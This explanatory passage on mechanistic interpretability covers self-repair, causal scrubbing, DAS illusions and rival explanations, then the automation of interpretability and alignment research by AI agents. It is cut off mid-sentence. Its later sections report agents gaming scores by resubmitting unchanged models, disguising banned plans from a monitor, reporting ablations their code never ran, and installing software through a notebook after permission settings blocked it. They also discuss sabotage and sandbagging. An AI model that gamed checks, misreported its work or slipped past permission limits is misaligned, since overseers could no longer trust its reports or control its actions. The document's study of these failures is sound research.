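Ablation can also understate a component's role because other components partly make up for the loss, as the backup name movers did in the IOI circuit. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it at the level of whole layers in the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In the most systematic study before 2026, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, though the natural interpretation is that backups switch on when the main component fails.

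Ahmad and colleagues think that it does have one, and that nothing switches on. In their account, some components oppose another component all the time, in proportion to its signal. They call these counterweights. Removing the signal also removes the opposition. If a later component's contribution to the right answer is E, they propose that

E = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant and γ is negative for a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. With the normal signal (λ = 1), the counterweight contributes −1, and with a neutral one (λ = 0) it contributes +1. If the main component's signal is worth 3 points by itself, removing it costs 3 points but recovers 2. The researcher sees a drop of 1 and concludes that the component matters a third as much as it does.

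Ordinary ablation tests only one dose, so it can't distinguish a proportional response from an all-or-nothing one. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in steps while the four models judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of about 9% of each direction's range. An older explanation, that the model's rescaling step amplifies whatever remains after an ablation, accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

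This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is present before anyone damages the model, but weaker evidence that all of it is. The main experiments used a single task with a one-token answer, and the researchers chose directions connected with words such as "true" and "lie". Three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the pattern. Either way, a small drop after ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers get a better estimate if they also remove the likely backups or try several doses.

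### Causal scrubbing

The usual test of faithfulness replaces all activations outside a circuit and leaves those inside it unchanged. It can show that a circuit contains the necessary parts, but not that each part does the job researchers assign to it. Causal scrubbing tests both by also replacing activations inside the circuit with values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If a component only detects whether a number is even, inserting its activation from a different even number should leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the full causal scrubbing procedure intervenes on every connection in the network.

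Redwood Research illustrates it with a small model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs "true" if either is. Component C and the third number should not matter. The test then works as follows:

1. Write down a graph of the model's computations, a simpler graph of what they supposedly represent, and a mapping between the two.
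2. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should represent "true".
3. Work backwards from the output. For D, pick another input for which D should also represent "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
4. For A, pick an input that matches (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, such as (6, 1, 9). For B, pick one that matches it in having a second number no higher than 3, such as (2, 3, 5). Take C's activation from any input.
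5. Do the same one step further back. A should use only the first number, so keep the 6 and take the other two numbers from a random input.
6. Run the model with all these swaps at once, repeat with new random choices, and compare the average performance with the original model's.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "true" for (5, 6, 7), even though D now uses activations from several unrelated inputs.

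Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether sequences of parentheses balance. A score of 100% matches the original model's performance, and 0% matches performance with shuffled labels. The explanation had three parts. One named three heads and what each checks, and the other two described where those heads get their information. The first part scored 88% with one of the others and 84% with the other, but all three together scored 72%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. A vague explanation can score well because it rules out very little, so a fair comparison needs equally specific explanations.

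The standard account of induction heads, that they look for the previous occurrence of the current token, did worse on the test. In a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding information paths that the simple account had left out.

It is hard to say how good 86% is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, commented a few months later that the team had not known how to interpret such numbers. Shlegeris has since said that the results led the team to abandon interpretability, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter noted that a published explanation of modular addition in a toy model had held up well under the same kind of test. Shlegeris now recommends judging work on model internals by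 whether it helps with a practical task, a standard similar to that of pragmatic interpretability.

An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, they permit the same swaps, so the test can't show which of them a component represents. An explanation can also score higher by omitting parts that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests. Causal scrubbing is also slow because, as Conmy and colleagues explain, the number of paths to run grows exponentially in a branching graph.

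### Directions that the model does not normally use

Causal scrubbing checks whether behaviour stays the same after swaps that shouldn't affect it. Researchers also make swaps that should change the answer in a particular way. They can find the direction that carries particular information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the intended change. But the training may find a direction that can change the answer but plays no part in the model's normal computation.

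Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so its output is always x. Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

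0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

Patching the third unit would have given the same output. The patch uses the first unit's difference between the runs to activate the second unit, a dormant pathway that the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They searched an MLP between the two groups of heads, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Patching the trained direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. But the MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations cannot affect its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, patching cut the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more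 confident in the right name.

By contrast, a direction trained on the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. It still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable removal, as expected if the model really uses that direction. Dormant pathways may also explain the puzzle about editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a common way of editing facts is close to patching a single direction, so it can work in a layer whether or not the fact is stored there.

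Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that even the toy network's third unit fails the proposed test. When they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one, since rescaling it restores the full 5. Rescaling also restores the full 5 for the misleading direction, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

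Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result matters much, because the patch switched the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. A percentage cut in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect, since lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the difference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit often send the same signal, so cutting the logit difference by nearly half by patching just one of them is significant.

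The strongest evidence is the patch of the entire MLP, which does not depend on how anyone divides up the direction. If the MLP normally carried the position signal, replacing all its activations should have weakened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might carry two copies of the signal that cancel out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. A dormant pathway may be perfectly good for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it is probably wrong as an account of how the model normally chooses a name.

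### Several explanations can pass the same tests

A true explanation may also have rivals that pass every test it passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could compute "A or B" and "not both" and check that the two hold together, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and check that either holds.

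The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

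As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because each task had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

XOR has only four possible inputs on which an explanation could fail. Language models have many more, and testing on them might rule out most rival explanations. But nobody can search a language model for every alternative, and researchers accept circuits whose scores are far from perfect, so more alternatives pass. Published circuits also seem to contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six circuits and found that removing 20% of the edges from two of them barely affected how well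 those two approximated the model.

A circuit that passes these tests is therefore a mechanism consistent with the evidence, but it may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. It matters more to someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because explanations that place the ability in different neurons lead to different edits. To choose between the explanations, researchers can run an experiment for which each predicts a different result.

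### Models with a known answer

No one can look up the correct explanation of a naturally trained model, so researchers build models whose correct explanation is known. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language designed for transformers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* gives the example of a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the sequence x, a, x, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In the transformer, an MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. A correct explanation has to say that the MLP does the marking and the attention head does the averaging.

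Compiled models have weights unlike those that ordinary training produces, so InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, trains new versions. The training aligns each model with the compiled circuit, so that swapping an activation between two inputs changes the output as it would in the program. It also penalises contributions from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers, and the correct circuit is still known. The 84 models based on RASP programs perform small tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, with circuits of about two components on average and ten at most. These models are now also used to test AI agents.

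A method that cannot recover a mechanism this small is unlikely to succeed on GPT-2, let alone a current model. Success is less informative, because the builders have removed much of what makes real models hard to explain. The penalty on outside components discourages the backups and scattered small contributions that complicated the IOI circuit. A method can also do well because of a setting that suits artificial models, as ACDC did with zero ablation. The known answer may also not be the only valid one. The XOR results suggest that other explanations of a compiled network could pass the same intervention tests, and a benchmark that accepts only the programmer's version would mark them wrong.

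### A checklist for published claims

- Did the researchers predict the result before running the experiment, and test it on prompts that they had not used to find the component?
- What did they insert in place of the original activation, and does another replacement give the same verdict?
- Could the metric have moved in either direction, and did removing random components from the same layer have a clearly smaller effect?
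- If they call a component unimportant, did they also remove its likely backups?
- If they patched a single direction, does patching the whole component have a similar effect?
- Do the experiments test what each part does, or only whether the part matters?
- Which rival explanation did they consider, and which experiment ruled it out?

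## Why the work is slow and why AI agents seem suited to it

Each question on that checklist takes at least one more experiment to answer, and someone has to design the experiment, write the code and interpret the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes human expertise as the bottleneck in this cycle. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), manual analysis is hard to extend to larger models and more varied tasks because of the effort and skill it demands. A growing number of researchers therefore want to hand this cycle to AI agents, language models that choose and run experiments, read the results and decide what to do next.

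### One turn of the loop

Wang and colleagues' work on the S-inhibition heads is an example of a single turn. They knew that these heads steer later heads away from "John" and wanted to know what information the heads pass on.

| Step | In the Mary and John study | Mostly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The heads pass on where the repeated name first occurred, or which name it is | human time |
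| Prompts | Write sentences that change the position but keep the name, and the reverse | human time |
| Code | Record the heads' outputs on these sentences and patch them into the original run | human time |
| Run | Run the model on all the sentences | computer time |
| Reading | Compare the two effects (2.31 for position, 0.99 for the name) | human time |
| Revision | Conclude that position matters more, and look for the heads that supply it | human time |

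Computation takes very little of the time for a model of this size. Running GPT-2 small takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each of its 124 million weights, or 3.5 billion for a fourteen-token prompt. Patching all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 500 trillion operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains ten trillion operations a second would finish in under a minute, but a person could easily spend all morning writing and debugging the code. Larger models need more computation, but the person still has to do the other five steps.

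Sharkey and colleagues divide circuit research into stages and find that one stage, working out what each part of a model does, is hard to standardise. Algorithms such as ACDC can already pick out the parts that matter for a task, but to explain those parts, researchers rely on intuition to form a hypothesis and design a custom experiment to test it. They usually repeat this process several times before they are satisfied, and their papers usually report only the final explanation.

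Few researchers report how long this work takes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that, with attribution graphs, it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for one prompt, even if the prompt has only tens of words. Current models often reason over thousands of words. As a hypothetical example, if 50 words took three hours and the time grew in proportion to length, 5,000 words would take 300 hours. The time could grow faster than that, because the number of pairs of positions that can influence each other grows faster than the length of the text.

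Researchers spend hours reading and sorting the features in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They sometimes started from automated labels for the features but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group related features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, when the model turned "National Digital Analytics Group" into an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt.

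### The labour in one dictionary

Labelling features is more repetitive than tracing circuits, so the time it takes is easier to estimate. If a dictionary has 131,072 features and a person spends five minutes on each, labelling them all takes 655,360 minutes, or about 10,900 hours. The table extends this illustrative estimate to the smallest and largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

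| Features | Hours at five minutes each | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | about 10,900 | about 5.5 |
| 300,000 | 25,000 | 12.5 |
| 30 million | 2.5 million | 1,250 |

A researcher can read a feature's strongest examples and write a label in five minutes. Steering the feature or finding out which later features it affects takes longer, and Anthropic's researchers had to run such tests to tell similar-looking features apart. Researchers would also lose much of this work each time they retrained the SAE, because most features do not recur.

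These totals alone don't justify using agents. One-shot pipelines, in which a language model reads examples chosen in advance and writes a description in one pass, already produce labels in bulk. Most questions about a model also require inspecting only a small fraction of its features. Agents would be more useful for testing a doubtful label with new prompts and a steering experiment. That takes people far longer than five minutes per feature, so they could do it for only a tiny share of the dictionary.

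Barez (2026) argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that automation would also help experts in other fields, such as doctors, who might want to question a model about its behaviour and correct it without learning how it works. An automated system would turn their questions into hypotheses about the model's internals, test these, explain the results in the experts' own terms and make the edits they ask for. The experts would stay in charge, and no interpretability researcher would have to be present.

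### A "dream problem" and its catches

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Tan gives three reasons: most experiments run entirely on a computer, researchers can test many claims causally, and many toolkits are available. General coding agents such as Claude Code could already look for a circuit in a chosen model without special preparation.

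An agent can study a language model using the model and some computing power, without anyone having to mix chemicals or recruit volunteers. The main obstacle is getting access to the model. Anyone can download an open model, but often only the developer can run experiments inside a leading commercial one. Even METR's investigators could not run the main model in the OpenAI incident. Computing also costs money. Tan points out that agents will have to decide which experiments are worth paying for, and Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder can take significant effort and money before anyone can use it to produce a single graph.

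The second of Tan's reasons, causal testing, is the most distinctive. An agent that claims a head copies names can remove the head, or give it different names, and measure the result, whereas an agent writing about the causes of a war can't rerun the war. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, chose mechanistic interpretability to try out automated research review partly because the field's claims often name a mechanism and an intervention that someone else can rerun. But an intervention can support a false explanation, as patches through dormant pathways do. Someone has to choose an intervention that could prove the claim wrong, and agents don't always do this. In one of Tan's examples, an agent's code for "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component appeared in a list.

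Methods in the field are also fairly standard, so an agent does not have to build its tools from scratch. *CircuitKIT* puts thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms into one workflow that a program can run from the command line on any suitably structured dataset. These algorithms can give different answers to the same question, so choosing between them takes some understanding of how each one fails. The stages that the toolkits cover were also already routine. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* notes that people explain circuits through a cycle of hypotheses and tests, much as an agent works. But researchers seldom publish that cycle, so an agent that learned the field from its papers would have read many explanations but few accounts of how researchers reached them.

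Sharkey and colleagues expect that fully automating current pipelines would not give satisfactory explanations, however cheap the labour became. The pipelines start from a task that a person has defined, and the resulting circuit may describe the model's average behaviour on that task well but its behaviour on any single prompt badly. Researchers have also chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes interpreting models look easier than it is. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability" and note that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. If they are right, the field needs better methods as well as more labour, and agents would have to help invent those methods.

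Inventing a method takes much longer than running an experiment. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum post, estimates that developing new approaches to interpretability would require AI that can handle projects of 40 to 1,000 hours. It extrapolates from past growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and forecasts with 66% confidence that AI will reach this level between 2027 and 2030. The post reports significant uncertainty about how to convert the time researchers spend on a paper into a task length.

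Short experiments also make it easy to mistake chance for a real result. If each test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of looking like a success, 20 independent tests will produce at least one false success 64% of the time. A person who spends a morning on each experiment will take weeks to run 20. An agent could run them all in an hour and report only the best result, so its speed is useful only if someone keeps count of the failures.

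The last argument for agents is urgency, since models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that leading models now help develop their successors, and asks whether they can speed up alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) to the same degree. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have many more promising directions for this research than people to pursue them.

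Urgency is a good reason to try agents, but it doesn't show that they will get the right answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that mistakes in this area are unusually dangerous. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes an error, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone notices the mistake. They think this could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

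### Agents with a score to improve

Agents have a great advantage when they can use a numerical score to check whether each attempt worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents such a task in Anthropic's fellows programme. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to retrain small open models to make them misbehave less. This involves a loop of proposing an idea, running it and checking the result, similar to the one in interpretability research, although the task itself is not interpretability.

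The study covered ten kinds of failure. One was deception, which here meant saying something that the model privately knows to be false when put under pressure. Others included sycophancy, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure the agents had three to five public benchmarks to improve. On each benchmark, with scores from 0 to 1,

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

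A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the shares closed on n benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of those shares. If an agent closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by neglecting a difficult benchmark.

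Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent:

1. read a shared survey of the literature and the scores of all earlier attempts;
2. proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results;
3. submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model;
4. trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU;
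5. sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result for the other agents.

The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them to test whether the methods generalised. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary, and the top-ranked method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Variety in the targets mattered, because agents that worked on a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

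### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

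For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But this compares the best of many attempts by agents with the average researcher's only attempt. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at only 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. If the people had seen those results, they would have changed something and tried again. The agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly luck.

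For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. They differed mainly in the refinements, so in this case the agents seem to have gained more from repeated trials than from a better idea.

Agents also make repeated trials cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. At the same rates, labelling the dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $1.6 million in human labour, or $44,000 if an agent took just as long. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine these methods.

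### What the scores missed

The capability check in this study shows how much depends on what researchers choose to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. All of these methods passed because the check used only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents had no reason to protect an ability beyond the level the check enforced.

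Some agents also tried to get around the rules. A monitor that read the agents' records after each run found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

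A gain on a benchmark may also fail to carry over to real use. In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Nine agents beat the human team on this measure, but The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

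### Questions without a score

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify and agree on, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Interpretability involves both. Testing whether removing a head lowers the logit difference more than removing a random head is a crisp task. Deciding whether "passes on the position of the repeated name" is the right description of that head is fuzzy, since several descriptions may fit the same measurements. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Training an agent on human approval for those tasks would teach it to make the mistakes that people accept.

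Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot deal with failures that have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. These are among the problems that people hope interpretability will uncover. Nobody can build a benchmark to score such a discovery in advance, because they would need to have made the discovery already.

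Existing interpretability scores are poor targets for optimization. One SAE benchmark ranked some flawed SAEs above a perfect one, and CPR rewards circuits that leave out opposing heads. Human researchers were slow to notice these problems. An agent with 150 attempts would probably exploit them within days, whether or not it recognized them as flaws.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes the better target of scoring interpretability methods by how useful they are. One agent develops a method for analysing a model and runs it once, without knowing which tasks will follow. A second agent then attempts a set of unfamiliar tasks, both with and without the results of that analysis. The method earns a reward if it makes the second agent more accurate or reduces the computing it needs. One possible task is to predict how much a better prompt could improve a model's performance. This task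 is suitable because the answer takes a lot of work to find by trial and error but is easy to check. According to the post, about 25 such tasks should be enough.

This would remove the need for people to judge each explanation, and it is close to what human researchers are already expected to do in pragmatic interpretability. But according to the post, it may not produce understanding. The post gives only a 5% chance that the winning methods would amount to a full account of a model, and a 15% chance that methods which don't study the model's internals would win every task. It also expresses doubt that a method rewarded on short texts would learn to recognise a model that is scheming towards a distant goal. Other questions in AI safety, such as what it would mean for a model to accept correction, have no agreed measure of success.

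### Choosing what to work on

Someone also has to choose which questions to study. Bowkis and colleagues list this as another task that is hard to supervise, because it means judging whether each line of research is worth pursuing and whether the whole body of work has gaps. Patching heads in GPT-2 small is easy to automate, but researchers might learn nothing useful about a current model from finding a thousand more circuits in that one.

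Chen and colleagues tested a narrower version of this problem. They gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result applies only to the choice of method, because people had already chosen and defined the failures and selected the benchmarks for both sets.

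When left to choose, the agents mostly followed the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used versions of one published technique. Two further agents could submit only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. Their winning methods scored at least as well on the target benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour in simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Following the literature works well where it is sound, but Cammarata now argues that interpretability researchers misread some of their field's founding examples. Agents that defer to published work could repeat such mistakes many times.

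Human judgement about which questions to pursue is also unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Google DeepMind's long effort to improve SAE scores is a more recent example of misdirected work. Agents might choose questions at least as well as people do, but nobody has a good way to measure this.

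### Review and trust

Tan thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they report. Some of their reports describe ablations that the code never performed. Bai and colleagues found that people took an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate an interpretability project. At that rate, reviewing all 1,601 of Chen and colleagues' attempts would take about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work because they could rank the methods by score and examine only the best. A thousand proposed explanations of attention heads would have no such ranking, so a reader would have to evaluate each one.

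Tan proposes automating the reviewing as well, since automation "will not advance interpretability" otherwise, but admits to not knowing how to evaluate the reviewing agent. A person could recheck a random 1% of the labels in the dictionary of 131,072 features. At five minutes each, this would take about 110 hours and give a good estimate of how many labels were wrong, but it would not identify the wrong ones among the other 99%.

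Using AI to study AI also seems circular. People want interpretability because they can't be sure what models are doing, and that doubt applies to the model doing the research too. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that having models interpret their predecessors is probably the only way to make models with trillions of parameters fully transparent.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why an honest agent's errors may be harder to catch than a person's. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be convincing. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Eventually, agents may offer arguments that people cannot follow.

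Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. If a second reviewer independently misses one in ten, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may miss exactly the same errors, and one in ten still gets through. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to do the research, to approve the code and to confirm suspected cheating, so their checks probably miss some of the same errors.

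An agent's experimental results are easier to verify in interpretability than in many other kinds of research. If an agent reports that a patch changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", a person can repeat the experiment with a few lines of ordinary code. Repeating it doesn't show whether the agent chose a fair experiment or drew the right conclusion from it. For that, a person or a model from another developer would be a better check than a second copy of the agent.

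A developer might also use a trusted, weaker model to work on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's retraining closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training of the released version. The two models were almost equal on a general capability index, at 156 and 158, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a much weaker model could do the same.

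None of this deals with an agent secretly working against its users. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave that case out to show that there is a problem even without it. Tan suggests using automated interpretability to study that case, by testing whether researchers can tell when an agent is sabotaging an experiment or deliberately underperforming.

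## What agents have done when given the work

In the interpretability studies published so far, agents have failed mostly through ordinary mistakes rather than sabotage. Their code crashed, their experiments did not test their hypotheses, or they misread the results. Agents have also explained most of a real arithmetic circuit correctly and raised an SAE's score higher than its designer thought possible.

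### Setting up an agent

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an early example of an agent that studies image models. A user asks a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?", and GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, answers by writing code that calls tools (Bau Lab, *Automated Interpretability*). These tools look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. If the top images all show dogs on grass, a one-shot pipeline would have to guess whether the dog or the grass matters, but MAIA can generate images of a dog on sand and an empty lawn and compare the neuron's responses.

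Such agents differ in how freely they can write code. The original MAIA had to fit each experiment into one prescribed function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, came to favour the same kind of freedom. In its *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), Bissell, Byun and Balsam say their biggest single lesson was to give agents access to a Jupyter notebook, which runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory. An agent using ordinary scripts may wait minutes for a model to load, hit a trivial error and have to start again, but in a notebook it can fix and rerun the faulty piece. Notebooks also keep the code, results and notes in one file that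 a person can review. The extra freedom creates a security risk. When permission settings stopped agents from installing software, some installed it through the notebook instead. The lessons come from several months of daily use, but Goodfire gives no measured comparison of agents with and without notebooks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents gained no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

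Memory is another difficulty. Much of what a researcher knows about a project is in old conversations and recollections of what failed, and the agent has access to neither. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having agents write plans, results and open questions to files that later agents read. But a long record can also keep an agent working on its earlier approach. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes an option to archive the history at intervals and continue with only the best program so far.

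Deciding when an agent should stop is also hard. A programmer can stop when the software passes its tests, but no such test shows that a research question has been answered. Most builders set a limit instead. For example, *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label what image models represent, and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds. A limit controls the cost, but an agent that runs out of attempts can end up reporting a guess.

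Finally, researchers have to decide how closely to direct an agent. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, began as an assistant that worked alongside a researcher, and a later version runs without supervision. In one test, Goodfire gave it a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. It found one that human researchers had already reported, which responds to ribosomal RNA genes. Goodfire often runs several agents on the same open question, since only one of them needs to find something useful.

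### Explaining the parts of a circuit

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most controlled test of agents on circuits. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, takes the 84 small models with known circuits from InterpBench and adds a description of what each of the 163 components does. The agent gets a list of the components in the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so it only has to explain the circuit, not find it.

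Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), studies one component at a time. In the model that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", it worked on the first-layer MLP as follows, using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

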